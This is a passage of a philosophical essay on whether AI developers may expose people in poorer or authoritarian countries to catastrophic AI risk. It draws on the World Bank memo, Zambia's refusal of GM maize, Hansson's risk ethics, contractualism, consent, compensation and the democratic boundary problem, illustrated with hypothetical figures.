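The third premise comes closest to the claim that people in dangerous places have less to lose from AI. Someone who is likely to die young is less likely to live long enough to get prostate cancer, but this reasoning applies only to harms that come late in life. If a poison kills children within a week, few of them would have died of something else first. An AI catastrophe in the next few years would be more like the poison than the cancer.

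Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson criticise the memo in their textbook *Economic Analysis, Moral Philosophy, and Public Policy* (2006). They trace its appeal to the idea that a policy is good if it satisfies people's preferences better overall. But people can prefer something because they are badly informed, and getting it may not make them better off. The people who breathe the smoke may not be the ones who receive the money. Even if everyone gained, it could be unfair for rich countries to take advantage of other people's poverty.

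### The case for letting poor people accept the risk

The best defence of the memo is based on trade between people who both expect to gain. "Economics, Ethics, and Public Policy", a chapter in Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's Macmillan economics textbook, presents such a case, along with objections about exploitation, fair treatment and paternalism.

Suppose a factory would expose either of the two women discussed earlier to a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, and offers $200 a year in compensation. The poorer woman earns $1,000 a year and would pay $20 to remove such a risk, while the richer one earns $50,000 and would pay $1,000. If each would accept the risk for roughly what she would pay to remove it, the poorer woman will want the factory and the richer one will turn it away. The poorer woman could fairly object to a ban meant to protect her, since it would deny her $200 a year, equal to a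 fifth of her income. People who find the trade repugnant could give her the money themselves, but if they don't, the ban leaves her worse off by her own standards.

This defence holds when the woman knows the risk, can refuse it and receives the money. Real cases often fail at least one of these conditions. EnvJustice's *Lawrence Summers' principle* (2013) gives the example of Alang, on the coast of India, where poor labourers break up old ships on the beach. The work endangers their health by exposing them to asbestos and heavy metals, but they have no real power to bargain over the damage.

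Many poor countries also rejected the trade. African governments adopted the Bamako Convention, a treaty against imports of hazardous waste, in January 1991, before Summers signed the memo. In 1994 the parties to the Basel Convention, a global waste treaty, agreed to ban exports of hazardous waste from the rich countries of the OECD to countries outside it. CounterPunch (1999) lists the United States among the few countries that still had not ratified the Basel Convention. Poor countries had pushed hard for the ban, so it didn't only reflect the squeamishness of rich people. Still, the ministers who negotiated it weren't the ones who needed the money, and some of their citizens may have preferred the money to the ban.

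### Caution from abroad

Protecting people from risk can harm them. Różyńska describes how early codes of research ethics kept children out of studies that offered them no direct benefit. Doctors then lacked medicines tested in children, who became known as "therapeutic orphans".

The political scientist Robert Paarlberg makes a similar complaint about genetically modified (GM) crops in a 2008 book reviewed in Dialogue Earth's *Starved for Science*. He argues that Europeans, who have more than enough food, have pushed their dislike of these crops onto Africans, who need better harvests. The Belfer Center's summary of the book adds that nearly two-thirds of Africans worked in agriculture but produced about 20% less per person than in 1970. Rich countries had used modern farm science to feed themselves and were now telling Africans not to use it.

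Zambia is the most famous case. In 2002 a drought left between two and three million Zambians short of food, and the United States offered partly genetically modified maize, which Americans had been eating for years. President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison and refused it, even when milled. Several neighbouring countries accepted milled GM maize, which farmers can't plant. Alarm about GM crops then spread to almost every African country, according to Reason's *Demon Seed*.

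Zambia's government gave its own reasons for refusing GM maize. Zambians ate maize at most meals, so a health problem too small to notice in America might have mattered more there. Officials also feared that GM maize would mix with local crops and that farmers would then lose their exports to Europe. The fear of losing exports partly supports Paarlberg, because it meant European caution could affect an African decision without any European giving an order. But Zambia had sent its own scientists abroad to study the question before it confirmed the refusal, so describing Africans as merely copying Europeans leaves out their own judgment.

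Paarlberg's critics also dispute how much Africans lost. *Does Africa Really Need Biotechnology for Agricultural Development?* (2009), from the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, quotes the development researchers Ian Scoones and Dominic Glover. They say Paarlberg dismisses other methods that have had good results in Africa, such as better pest and soil management. If they are right, a country that refuses GM seeds gives up less than he claims. Their argument is reasonable for farming over decades, but better farming methods could not have fed a family that needed food that month.

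If no other food was available, refusing the maize was wrong, as some invented numbers show. Suppose hunger gives a Zambian woman a 2% chance of dying that season, the maize would halve it, and the maize itself brings a 1-in-100,000 chance of fatal illness. The benefit is a thousand times the risk. A well-fed woman in London would face the same risk from the maize and gain almost nothing. The rule that the benefit to each person should outweigh the risk to her therefore supports accepting the maize in Zambia and refusing it in London, so a uniform standard doesn't require the same decision everywhere. In practice the World Food Programme found other grain for Zambia, so the actual harm from the refusal depended on how much longer people had to wait for food.

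Hungry people had little say in this. Mwanawasa had won a disputed election the previous year with less than 30% of the vote. News reports described villagers breaking into stores to take the maize their government had called poison.

### What separates the cases

The objection to a looser standard is stronger when the danger people already face is itself an injustice. A company that has polluted a district can't fairly use residents' poor health as a reason to expose them to more danger. But the objection stands even without injustice. The advisers to HHS treated a tsunami, which nobody causes, in the same way as political violence. Injustice also gives people a stronger claim to a remedy, so it can count against excessive caution as well as recklessness.

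The differences between the cases depend more on whether the people exposed to the risk also benefit. The leukaemia patient gains from the drug and the hungry woman gains from the maize, but villagers gain nothing from waste if an official in the capital receives the payment for it.

The last consideration is whether people chose the risk. The next section discusses what kind of consent could make a risk acceptable, but even in medicine consent is not enough. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission holds that reviewers must find the risks reasonable in relation to the benefits before researchers may ask anyone to volunteer. So even if people in country B said in a survey that they would accept more risk from AI, developers would still need to show that the particular risk was reasonable.

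### A faster AI timetable

Suppose companies release advanced AI a year earlier by doing less safety work. They can't treat the added risk as less serious in region B because people there already die younger. They can count the deaths that getting medicines sooner would prevent, if those medicines reach B.

Malaria gives a rough idea of how much extra risk this could justify. It kills about 570,000 people a year in Africa, which has about 1.5 billion people. If a year's head start brought everyone a fully effective vaccine a year sooner, it would save as many African lives as a 0.038% chance of extinction (about 1 in 2,600) would take on average. If the vaccine had only a 25% chance of reaching people, the figure would fall to about 1 in 10,500. Counting years of life instead of deaths would justify somewhat more risk in both cases, because malaria kills mostly young children. Even a head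 start that prevented every death in Africa for a year, about 11 million, would justify an added risk of only about 0.7%.

These sums leave out future generations and any benefit of earlier AI besides saving lives. They still show that malaria alone can't justify adding a percentage point to the chance of extinction to get AI a year earlier. The prioritarian argument for speed doesn't change this, because the people who need the vaccine would also die in the catastrophe.

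Many of the people in danger also suffer from injustice, since rich countries could have paid for bed nets and clinics long ago. A company that cites their deaths as a reason to develop AI faster would be more convincing if it had committed to supplying them with the medicines. The people in danger have not chosen the faster timetable, either directly or through a government that could have stopped it.

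### A slower AI timetable

People who want AI soon could compare delaying it to the campaign against GM crops. They could argue that healthy people in rich countries would be slowing down a technology because it frightens them, while sick people in poor countries died waiting for it.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the delay is for. If it makes extinction less likely, people in B benefit as much as people in A. They don't need a clinic, a refrigerator or money to receive this protection, though they need most of these for a new medicine. European caution about GM food gave hungry Zambians no comparable benefit. But Paarlberg's complaint would fit well if the delay mainly protected office jobs in rich countries, because people in B would lose treatments for the sake of those jobs.

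Rich countries' caution could also affect B through rules for ordinary medical software. Suppose an AI system misses 8% of tuberculosis cases on chest X-rays, and a good radiologist misses 5%. A hospital in A would be right to reject the system. In a district of B where nobody reads the X-rays, it could save many lives. If the developer withdrew it everywhere because it failed A's test, patients in B would lose it because of a standard that makes sense only where there is a radiologist. To be fair to each patient, the system should be compared with the care she would otherwise get. This reasoning doesn't loosen the standard for extinction risk, or for a hacking tool that does nothing for her.

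A delay also prolongs existing injustices. Governments that ask for one could reduce the harm to the poor by paying for existing malaria treatment, and by letting useful medical systems go ahead while holding back the dangerous ones. If they do neither, the people who die in the meantime have a serious complaint, even if the delay is right on balance.

They would also have had no part in the decision. Zambians who disagreed with Mwanawasa about the maize could at least vote against him at the next election, but they would have no such vote over a pause agreed between Washington and Beijing, or over a decision by the two governments to go faster.

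## When is it wrong to expose people to a risk they did not choose?

Almost everything people do puts others at some small risk. A woman who drives to work slightly raises the chance that a stranger on the pavement will die that day, and she hasn't asked his permission. If everyone had a right against every risk, she couldn't drive, and he couldn't heat his house with coal because the smoke might damage her lungs. If no one had any right against risk, she could do anything to him as long as the expected benefits to everyone exceeded the expected harm. Any sensible view of when AI companies may endanger people in countries B and C lies between these two extremes.

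One compromise is to ignore small risks. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers this as a reply to the objection that a right against risk would forbid ordinary life. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reports that people usually propose a limit of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million for a risk of death, and hardly ever one above 1 in 10,000. The AI researchers' median estimate of 10% is a thousand times the 1 in 10,000 limit, although it also covers outcomes short of extinction.

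Hansson doubts that a theory of rights can justify a minimum probability below which imposing a risk violates no one's rights. He cites Robert Nozick's point that stealing a pin violates the owner's rights even though the loss is tiny. If a harm can violate rights however small it is, it is hard to see why a risk must reach some minimum probability to do so.

A company can also get round a limit by dividing a large risk into small ones. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying that figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, the total chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

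### Adding up gains and losses

On an expected-value view, we should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for everybody, and choose the act with the highest total. The usual argument for this view is that good and bad luck even out over many decisions. In Hansson's example, the expected number of road deaths in a region is 400 a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. A government that keeps choosing the policy with fewer expected deaths will almost certainly save many lives.

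This argument doesn't work for extinction, which can happen only once. No run of good luck afterwards could make up for it. Expected value might still be the best way to decide whether to launch superintelligence, but its supporters need another argument for using it there.

The view doesn't permit every small risk. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a great many for one product. He takes that number seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

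Hansson mainly objects that the totals leave out who gains and who loses. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one man. Not everybody will agree, since ten expected deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness.

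His complaint is more convincing when the benefit to each person is small. Imagine an AI agent that saves 200 million office workers in country A five hours a year each. Criminals also use it to attack hospitals in country C, and 100 patients a year die as a result. At $20 an hour, the time saved is worth $20 billion. Even if each death is valued at $6.4 million, the value of a statistical life in rich countries, the loss is $640 million. The total benefit is about thirty times the loss, but the patients in C get none of it.

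A defender could answer that people lose from some decisions and gain from others, so nearly everyone does well in the long run if governments choose the options with the greatest net benefit. That is plausible within a well-run country, but much less so between countries if A keeps getting the benefits and C the harm.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks what can override it. His first proposal, that a risk must bring the exposed person a benefit that outweighs it, is too strict, because most of the drivers who endanger someone do nothing for her. But she may drive too, and letting everybody drive can benefit each of them. People can also exchange different risks. A man who lives beside a paint factory may never buy paint but may use medicines from a factory that endangers somebody else.

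Such an exchange can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in safety and comfort. He therefore concludes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

To apply this to AI using the earlier examples, suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise offers 20 more years of life. Everyone in country A would get the extra years, but people in B and C have only a 25% chance of getting them. In C, AI also entrenches the regime and lowers the quality of life from 0.7 to 0.5, so the table converts C's years into years of free life.

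| | Average years left without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 45 | 58.5 | +13.5 |
| Country B | 35 | 36 | +1 |
| Country C | 24.5 | 18 | −6.5 |

The launch fails Hansson's test in C, where people would be worse off. People in B would gain a little, but they would run the same risk as people in A for less than a tenth of the benefit. Their position is like that of the class that does the dangerous work. To give them the same gain as people in A, developers and governments would have to raise their chance of access from 25% to about 94%.

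One difficulty is deciding what to compare the launch with. People in B gain a year compared with never having AI, but they may lose compared with a safer launch five years later. It is also unclear where one system ends and another begins. People in B have benefited greatly from vaccines and mobile phones, so if the "system" includes all modern technology, a company could defend almost any risk as part of a good bargain. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and accepts that it needs more detail.

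The rule rightly requires a company to justify exposing a particular woman in B to the risk, and showing that the world as a whole gains is not enough. But the company could satisfy the rule without asking her.

### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism, a theory the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, also protects individuals from being sacrificed for a larger total benefit. An act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person's complaint counts separately. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people a slight discomfort. No single person's discomfort is nearly as bad as Bob's death, so killing him is wrong however many people it would help.

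Bob's death is certain in this example. When nobody knows who will die, contractualists disagree about how strong each person's complaint is. On the ex ante version, a person who faces a 1% chance of death has a complaint 1% as strong as a complaint against certain death. On the ex post version, if it is almost certain that somebody will die, that person has a full complaint, even though nobody knows who it will be.

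Rüger (2018) explains the difference in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with a case from Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante version. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine will save them all but permanently paralyse one leg in each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child on average. Frick would choose it, because the doctors could truthfully tell every family that it was the better choice for their child. On the ex post version, the doctors should choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg, since no child's complaint about a paralysed leg is as strong as the complaint on behalf of a child who dies.

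Frick treats a third vaccine very differently. It would cure 999,000 children but certainly fail 1,000 others, whom the doctors can already name. The number of deaths is about the same, but the doctors couldn't tell those 1,000 families that the choice of vaccine had been best for their children.

An AI launch whose risks and benefits reached everyone equally would resemble the risky vaccine. A hacking tool that can shut down hospitals only in country C is closer to the third vaccine, because its makers know where the victims will be. So the ex ante version gives a good reason to object to regional harm even when a company can't name which patients will die.

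Rüger objects that this makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of which have extra-heavy glass. You must choose between letting him shoot the hostage behind ordinary glass, who will die, and letting him shoot at the other 25, whom the cracking glass will disfigure. Disfigurement lowers each person's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5.

If you can see that Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, contractualists say you should save her from death, even though the villain will then disfigure the other 25 hostages. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he disfigures 25, so ex ante contractualism implies that you should let him kill. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should make it right to let someone die.

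By the same reasoning, a company could make a dangerous tool easier to justify by not finding out which hospitals it threatens. Frick can partly answer this, because he allows doctors to use a vaccine without finding out whom it will fail if the test would be unreasonably expensive. A developer that could cheaply check which hospitals are exposed would not have that excuse. But this answer doesn't help with the hostages, because no test is available in their case.

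The ex post version seems to have the opposite problem of forbidding too much. Endörfer considers people who never fly but live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of serious injury from falling aircraft parts. If ten million people live there, about ten will be seriously injured. Each of them loses more than any passenger would lose by not flying, so their complaints would be enough to prohibit all flights.

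Endörfer defends a limited form of the ex post version, which gives full weight only to harms that are almost sure to strike somebody and allows many risky activities if the victims receive enough compensation. He also thinks a practice that kills can be justified if it prevents more deaths than it causes. For example, ambulances may run red lights to reach a dying patient, even if one occasionally hits a pedestrian, but not to deliver medicine for a cold.

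This defence has a strange result for AI. If a regional harm is almost certain to kill one patient in C, her complaint counts in full. A 10% chance of extinction is not almost certain to kill anybody, because there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. Endörfer allows contractualists to discount a complaint about that risk to 10% of its full weight, as they would on the ex ante version.

The number of people at risk wouldn't strengthen the complaint, because each person has the same 10% chance of death whether the danger threatens ten people or eight billion. When individual complaints are comparable, Endörfer would choose between policies by the number of people affected, which helps in some cases. But contractualism still explains what is wrong with a harm that falls on C much better than what is wrong with putting everyone at risk.

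### Why equal risk is not enough

A risk of extinction might at least seem fair, because everyone faces the same danger. Here are three ways to put ten people at risk, each with one expected death.

| | Each person's chance of death | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that all ten die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known person will die | 100% for one, none for the rest | 0% | 0% |
| Ten independent risks | 10% | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |
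| One shared risk | 10% | 90% | 10% |

Like the risky manoeuvre in the mine, the shared risk is fair both before and after the event, so if fairness between people were all that mattered, a danger to the whole of humanity would be the best kind of risk to impose.

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that a preference for spreading risk equally conflicts with a special aversion to catastrophes, even in a group of two people. His proof assumes that the risks are independent and that how bad an outcome is depends only on how many people die.

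Suppose that under one option Ada will certainly die, and under another she and Ben will each face an independent 50% risk of death. Under the second option, there is a 25% chance that both live, a 50% chance that one dies and a 25% chance that both die. Let D1 be the badness of one death and D2 the badness of two. The first option then has a badness of D1, and the second has an average badness of 0.5 × D1 + 0.25 × D2. The second is better only if D2 is less than twice D1.

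Someone who especially dislikes catastrophes thinks the reverse, that two deaths together are more than twice as bad as one. She would have to let Ada die to avoid the chance of losing both. Nobody can consistently hold both preferences if only the number of deaths matters.

We can avoid this problem by dropping that assumption and letting the fairness of people's chances matter as well. A person can then care about both fairness and avoiding catastrophe, but sometimes has to give up some of one for the other. Suppose a company can test a dangerous system in two ways. An open test brings a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. A test confined to country B, which has 80 million people, brings a 1% chance of killing everyone there. Both have 800,000 expected deaths. The open test spreads the risk equally, while the confined test ensures that humanity survives but makes people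 in B a hundred times more likely to die than the open test would. An aversion to extinction could become a reason to concentrate danger in one country. The company should clearly run neither test unless something important depends on the testing.

Ten deaths together are not obviously worse than ten separate ones. If ten people each face a 10% risk of death, a shared risk leaves a 90% chance that nobody dies, while independent risks leave a 65% chance that at least one person does. But extinction destroys more than the lives of the people who die. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, discusses two accounts of what else is lost. Frick holds that humanity has a value of its own, which gives each generation a reason to keep it going. Samuel Scheffler argues that much of the meaning in people's lives depends on their belief that others will live after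 them.

McLaughlin is cautious about both. The suffering of the people who die already gives everyone a stronger reason to prevent a catastrophe, and an account of what makes humanity valuable may favour one culture's ideals. He also notes that young people who fear climate change have not generally fallen into the complete despair that Scheffler's argument might lead us to expect, and that many indigenous peoples have already suffered mass death and the devastation of their cultures. If the confined test went wrong, the people of country B could likewise lose their families, their language and everything they had built together, even though humanity would survive.

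### Asking people first

Häggström begins his paper by asking you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and you could do so because he asked. Häggström wrote this in August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, and compared the driver with Sam Altman, who had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering. A powerful AI system could do far more good than saving five minutes, as Häggström accepts, but it also puts far more lives at risk, and nobody knows how likely the harm is.

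Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The government carried out the test without asking anyone outside the project. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the decision may still have been wrong. An engineer who lets a heavy lorry cross a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing has acted badly even if the bridge holds.

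If consent worked as it does in medicine, each person could refuse the risk. Häggström admits that this would stop every large project, since somebody always objects, and that much of the world's wealth comes from such projects. But anything less than a veto leaves some people exposed to a risk they rejected. He concludes that medical informed consent doesn't suit decisions on this scale. He wants democratic consent instead, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue.

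Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* (2026) criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent and asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

This would give people in poorer countries much more influence than they have now. If a solid majority means 60%, about 4.8 billion people would have to agree to a launch. High-income countries have roughly 1.4 billion people, so they couldn't approve one alone.

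Many of the people whose agreement would count can't give it freely. A government like C's could announce that 95% of its citizens were in favour, and nobody could check. Leaving C's people out would be no better, because they face the danger too.

Even if 60% of people sincerely agreed, 3.2 billion others would be exposed to a risk they had rejected or never considered. A majority can't waive the minority's complaint the way a patient waives her own by consenting to surgery. Majority consent is more like a vote for a tax, which people may have to accept if the procedure is fair and the burden isn't extreme. A risk of death for everyone is about as extreme as a burden can be, so a majority vote seems necessary for a launch but not always sufficient.

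Hansson doubts that anyone can settle whether a risk is acceptable by asking what reasonable people would choose. Some would pick the option with the best average result, and others would avoid the worst possible one. If a philosopher assumes that everybody uses the same rule, the conclusion comes from that rule, and the imagined agreement adds no support. A company would face the same problem if it argued that people who understood what AI could do for them would agree to the risk.

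Häggström suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He may be right, but pollsters have not asked people in places like country B about that choice.

### Deaths during a delay

If advanced AI would save lives, people who delay it are also making a decision about other people's lives without their consent.

People usually think that letting someone die is less bad than killing them. A man who gives nothing to a malaria charity may let a child die, but few people think he is as bad as someone who poisons a well. A company that spends another year on safety tests is more like the man who doesn't donate. It withholds a possible benefit, and patients don't usually have a right to a medicine that nobody has invented.

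A ban on AI development is harder to defend as a mere failure to help, because it stops a willing company from developing technology that could help. Suppose a doctor is willing to treat a dying woman and someone blocks the door. She has a complaint against the person blocking the door that she wouldn't have against a doctor who never came.

Still, some rescues are too dangerous to allow. Suppose a volunteer wants to bring the woman her medicine by driving at 150 kilometres an hour through a crowded market. If he would probably kill several shoppers, the police are right to stop him even though she will die, because she has no right to a rescue that kills other people. But if the danger to the shoppers were one in a billion, police who stopped him would share the blame for her death. Blocking a rescue is close to killing only when the rescue is safe enough, and the two sides disagree about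 whether AI is safe enough.

The purpose of taking a risk also matters, as with Endörfer's ambulances. Rushing a cancer drug to dying patients is much easier to justify than rushing an office assistant to market before a competitor's.

In many cases, we don't need to decide whether letting people die is as bad as killing them. If we generously assume that successful AI would immediately prevent every death in the world, a year's delay would result in about 62 million deaths, as many as an extra 0.8% chance of extinction would cause on average. The table shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile.

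| How bad it is to cause a death, compared with letting one happen | AI prevents every death | AI prevents one death in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.8 percentage points | 0.08 |
| Twice as bad | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Ten times as bad | 0.08 | 0.008 |

If a year of safety work cuts the risk from 10% to 8%, it is worth doing in every row, even if delay counts as killing. If it cuts the risk by only 0.1 points, whether it is worth doing depends on the moral comparison and on how many deaths AI would prevent. These sums count only people alive today, and including future generations would usually strengthen the case for delay.

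Another advantage of a delay is that people can end it if they come to think it was a mistake, while nobody can reverse extinction. But people who die during the delay can't get their lives back either, so they could fairly ask for something in return. If Hansson's rule applies to caution as well as to danger, those who benefit most from a delay owe help to the people it harms most.

### Compensation, before and after

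When AI causes a regional harm, the developer can at least pay for some of the damage. If hackers use its system to close a hospital in B for a week, the developer can restore the computers and compensate staff and patients. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm too large for anyone to realistically repair. On that view, a small company shouldn't release a tool that could do $50 billion of damage to a foreign banking system, however unlikely the damage is, if the company could never pay for it.

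The timing of compensation also matters. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when part of an aircraft falls on him. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate him for the injury. His risk was one in a million, so paying him 50 cents beforehand would have the same average value as paying him $500,000 only if he was injured. With ten million people under the flight path, the airlines would expect to spend $5 million either way. But it would be callous to tell Jeb in hospital that the 50 cents he received earlier was his compensation.

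Endörfer thinks ex ante contractualism can't explain why this is callous, because people judging only by their prospects might prefer a dollar in advance to the promise of $500,000. An AI company could similarly offer each person in B a small phone credit in exchange for giving up any right to sue, but the credit would be a poor substitute for help after an accident.

Victims can't always be compensated afterwards, even for a regional harm. Some may be dead, and others may be impossible to identify. In Hansson's example, a chemical raises the number of leukaemia cases among 1,000 people from ten to 15, and nobody can tell which five patients are its victims. The developer of a faulty AI system that slightly raised the death rate in C's clinics would face the same problem, and C's medical records might be too poor to show the increase. The developer could pay all the patients a share, or pay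 for better clinics, but it couldn't compensate the victims individually.

After extinction, there would be nobody left to compensate. Any compensation would have to come early enough for people to use it themselves before the catastrophe, since they could not leave it to their children.

Suppose an early launch adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction and, as in the factory example, the poorer woman would accept a risk of that size for $20 and the richer one for $1,000. A company would have to pay $1 billion to compensate 50 million people like the poorer woman, and $50 billion for the same number of people like the richer one.

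These prices put a lower value on the poorer woman's life, which was also the mistake in the World Bank memo. A company that paid everyone in the world $1,000 would need $8 trillion, more than the yearly output of any country except the United States and China. Companies that expect AI to make the world enormously richer might one day be able to afford that, but they would have to pay before knowing whether they were right.

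The poorer woman might well take the $20, because it would buy food. Some would say she chooses freely, since the offer gives her another option and she knows best what she needs. Others would say she is too hungry to choose freely. One test is whether she would still accept the offer if she had enough to live on. She would probably refuse $20, as the richer woman would, but she might accept $1,000. Agreements made in poverty can still count, but when a poor person accepts a very low price, that is weak evidence that the price is fair.

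Paying a person in B to accept a risk of extinction doesn't buy her consent, because she faces the same risk if she refuses the money. The payment is more like the compensation a government gives a farmer when it takes his field for a road. That can be fair, but the government has legal authority over the farmer, and he can challenge the price in court. No AI company has that kind of authority over people in B.

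Rich countries might do better to compensate people with extra years of life. The average person in B has 35 years left, so a 10% chance of extinction shortens her expected life by 3.5 years. If clinics and clean water added five years, as in the earlier example, she would have 40 years left without the launch and an average of 36 with it, not counting anything AI might do for her. Since that is still a year more than she has now, the clinics and clean water would fully compensate her by Nozick's definition, which requires only that compensation leave people no worse off than they would have been.

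She could answer that clinics would have given her 40 years without the risk. If rich countries already had a duty to help pay for those clinics, they would be trying to compensate her for the risk with something they owed her.

In country C, any payment might have to pass through a government that keeps it. The rulers could accept the money on behalf of people who never saw it and then tell the company that their country had agreed.

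## Who should have a say, and who has one now

A ruler who takes a company's money and announces that his country has agreed is claiming to speak for people who may have no safe way to contradict him. Finding someone better to speak for them is hard. Supporters of democracy generally think the members of a group should decide things as equals, but that doesn't settle who belongs to the group, a question philosophers call the boundary problem.

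### Affected, or subject to the law

The all-affected principle is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It goes back to the Roman law maxim that what touches all should have the approval of all. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains that it appeals to modern democrats because people can reduce the dangers they face when they have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Without a say, they are subject to forces they barely control.

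If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, then a farmer in Malawi should have a say in the launch of an AI that could kill everyone, as should a voter in California. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle reaches nearly as far for ordinary decisions. Whom a decision affects depends on what the group making it decides, which depends on who is in the group. To avoid this circularity, he would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which points towards some kind of world government.

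Critics object that this principle would give too many people a say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who buys a candy bar with money he could have sent to a poor family in South Asia. If that counts as affecting the family, every decision would require consulting a large part of the world. This is a good objection to the principle in general, but it matters less for AI catastrophe, because a decision that may kill someone affects her on any reasonable definition.

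The main rival is the all-subjected principle. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, defines it as the view that a say should go to all and only those subjected to a decision, usually meaning those a law coerces or places under a duty. A Californian law on AI safety binds companies in California but nobody in Ghana, so Ghanaians would have no vote on it. The obvious difficulty is that a decision can harm people it doesn't bind. Smoke from one country can ruin another's crops, and AI risk crosses borders in a similar way.

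Defenders of the rival view can agree that the farmers have a complaint and still deny that they need a vote. In *Defining the demos*, the philosopher Ben Saunders compares a people to an individual, who may run her own life as she likes but may not injure others. On this account, Californians have no right to endanger Ghanaians, however the vote goes. This answer is convincing for a hacking tool that shuts down hospitals abroad, but less so for a launch that carries both a risk and a large benefit. Someone then has to decide how much risk is too much, and if only Californians vote, they would be setting the limits of their own power.

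People can also have a say without a vote. When American factories caused acid rain in Canada, Canada could negotiate for less pollution or for compensation, and the encyclopedia suggests that a fair and effective negotiation system would satisfy the all-affected principle. Negotiation is probably the most realistic way to give people a say over AI. But country B has much less to bargain with than Canada, which is a rich neighbour and major trading partner of the United States.

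Miller's *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* usefully separates who decides from what they decide about. Americans could keep control of their schools, taxes and most of their AI industry while a wider group decided only whether anyone may build superintelligence.

### How much say each person should have

If everyone affected gets a say, people with little at stake could outvote people with a lot at stake. Suppose a plan would save an hour for each of 60 people but shorten the lives of 40 others by ten years each. If each person had one vote, the 60 would win.

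*Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) proposes that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this principle already explains much of what democracies do. A town plans its own streets because outsiders have little at stake, and a woman chooses her own religion because she is the one who lives with the choice. Citizens have equal votes in national elections because their stakes are roughly equal. By the same reasoning, decisions with worldwide consequences call for some kind of world government.

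One way to measure a person's stake in a decision is by how much better one option would be for them than the other. If everybody votes for the option that is better for them, and each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, the option with the larger total benefit wins, because the winning side's votes add up to what its members gain and the losing side's votes add up to what its members lose. The formula can also give extra weight to changes in the lives of people who are badly off.

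Who should have a say then depends on what counts as a stake. The table uses the launch from the previous section, which has a 10% chance of killing everyone and offers 20 more years of life if it succeeds. People in A are certain to get access, while those in B and C have a 25% chance, and C's regime uses AI to tighten its control. The three countries have equal populations.

| What counts as a stake | A's share of the say | B's | C's |
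|---|---|---|---|
| One life each | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Average years left | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| Expected gain if the launch succeeds | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Launching compared with never launching | 64% | 5% | 31% |
| The same, with priority for the worse off | 44% | 5% | 51% |
| Launching now compared with in five years | 38% | 33% | 29% |

Weighting people's say by expected gain is hard to defend, because it gives no say to those who would only lose. Weighting by years left would give a student several times as much say as her grandmother. Adjusting those years for quality would lower C's share to 23%, and people would lose influence because their government mistreats them.

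People in B have almost no say when a launch is compared with no launch, because their large risk and large possible benefit nearly cancel out, leaving a small average gain. A and B, with 69% of the weight, would approve the launch. If the formula gave priority to the worse off, so that a 10% change in someone's expected years counted equally whether she had many or few, the launch would narrowly fail. A technical choice about the formula can therefore decide whether the launch goes ahead.

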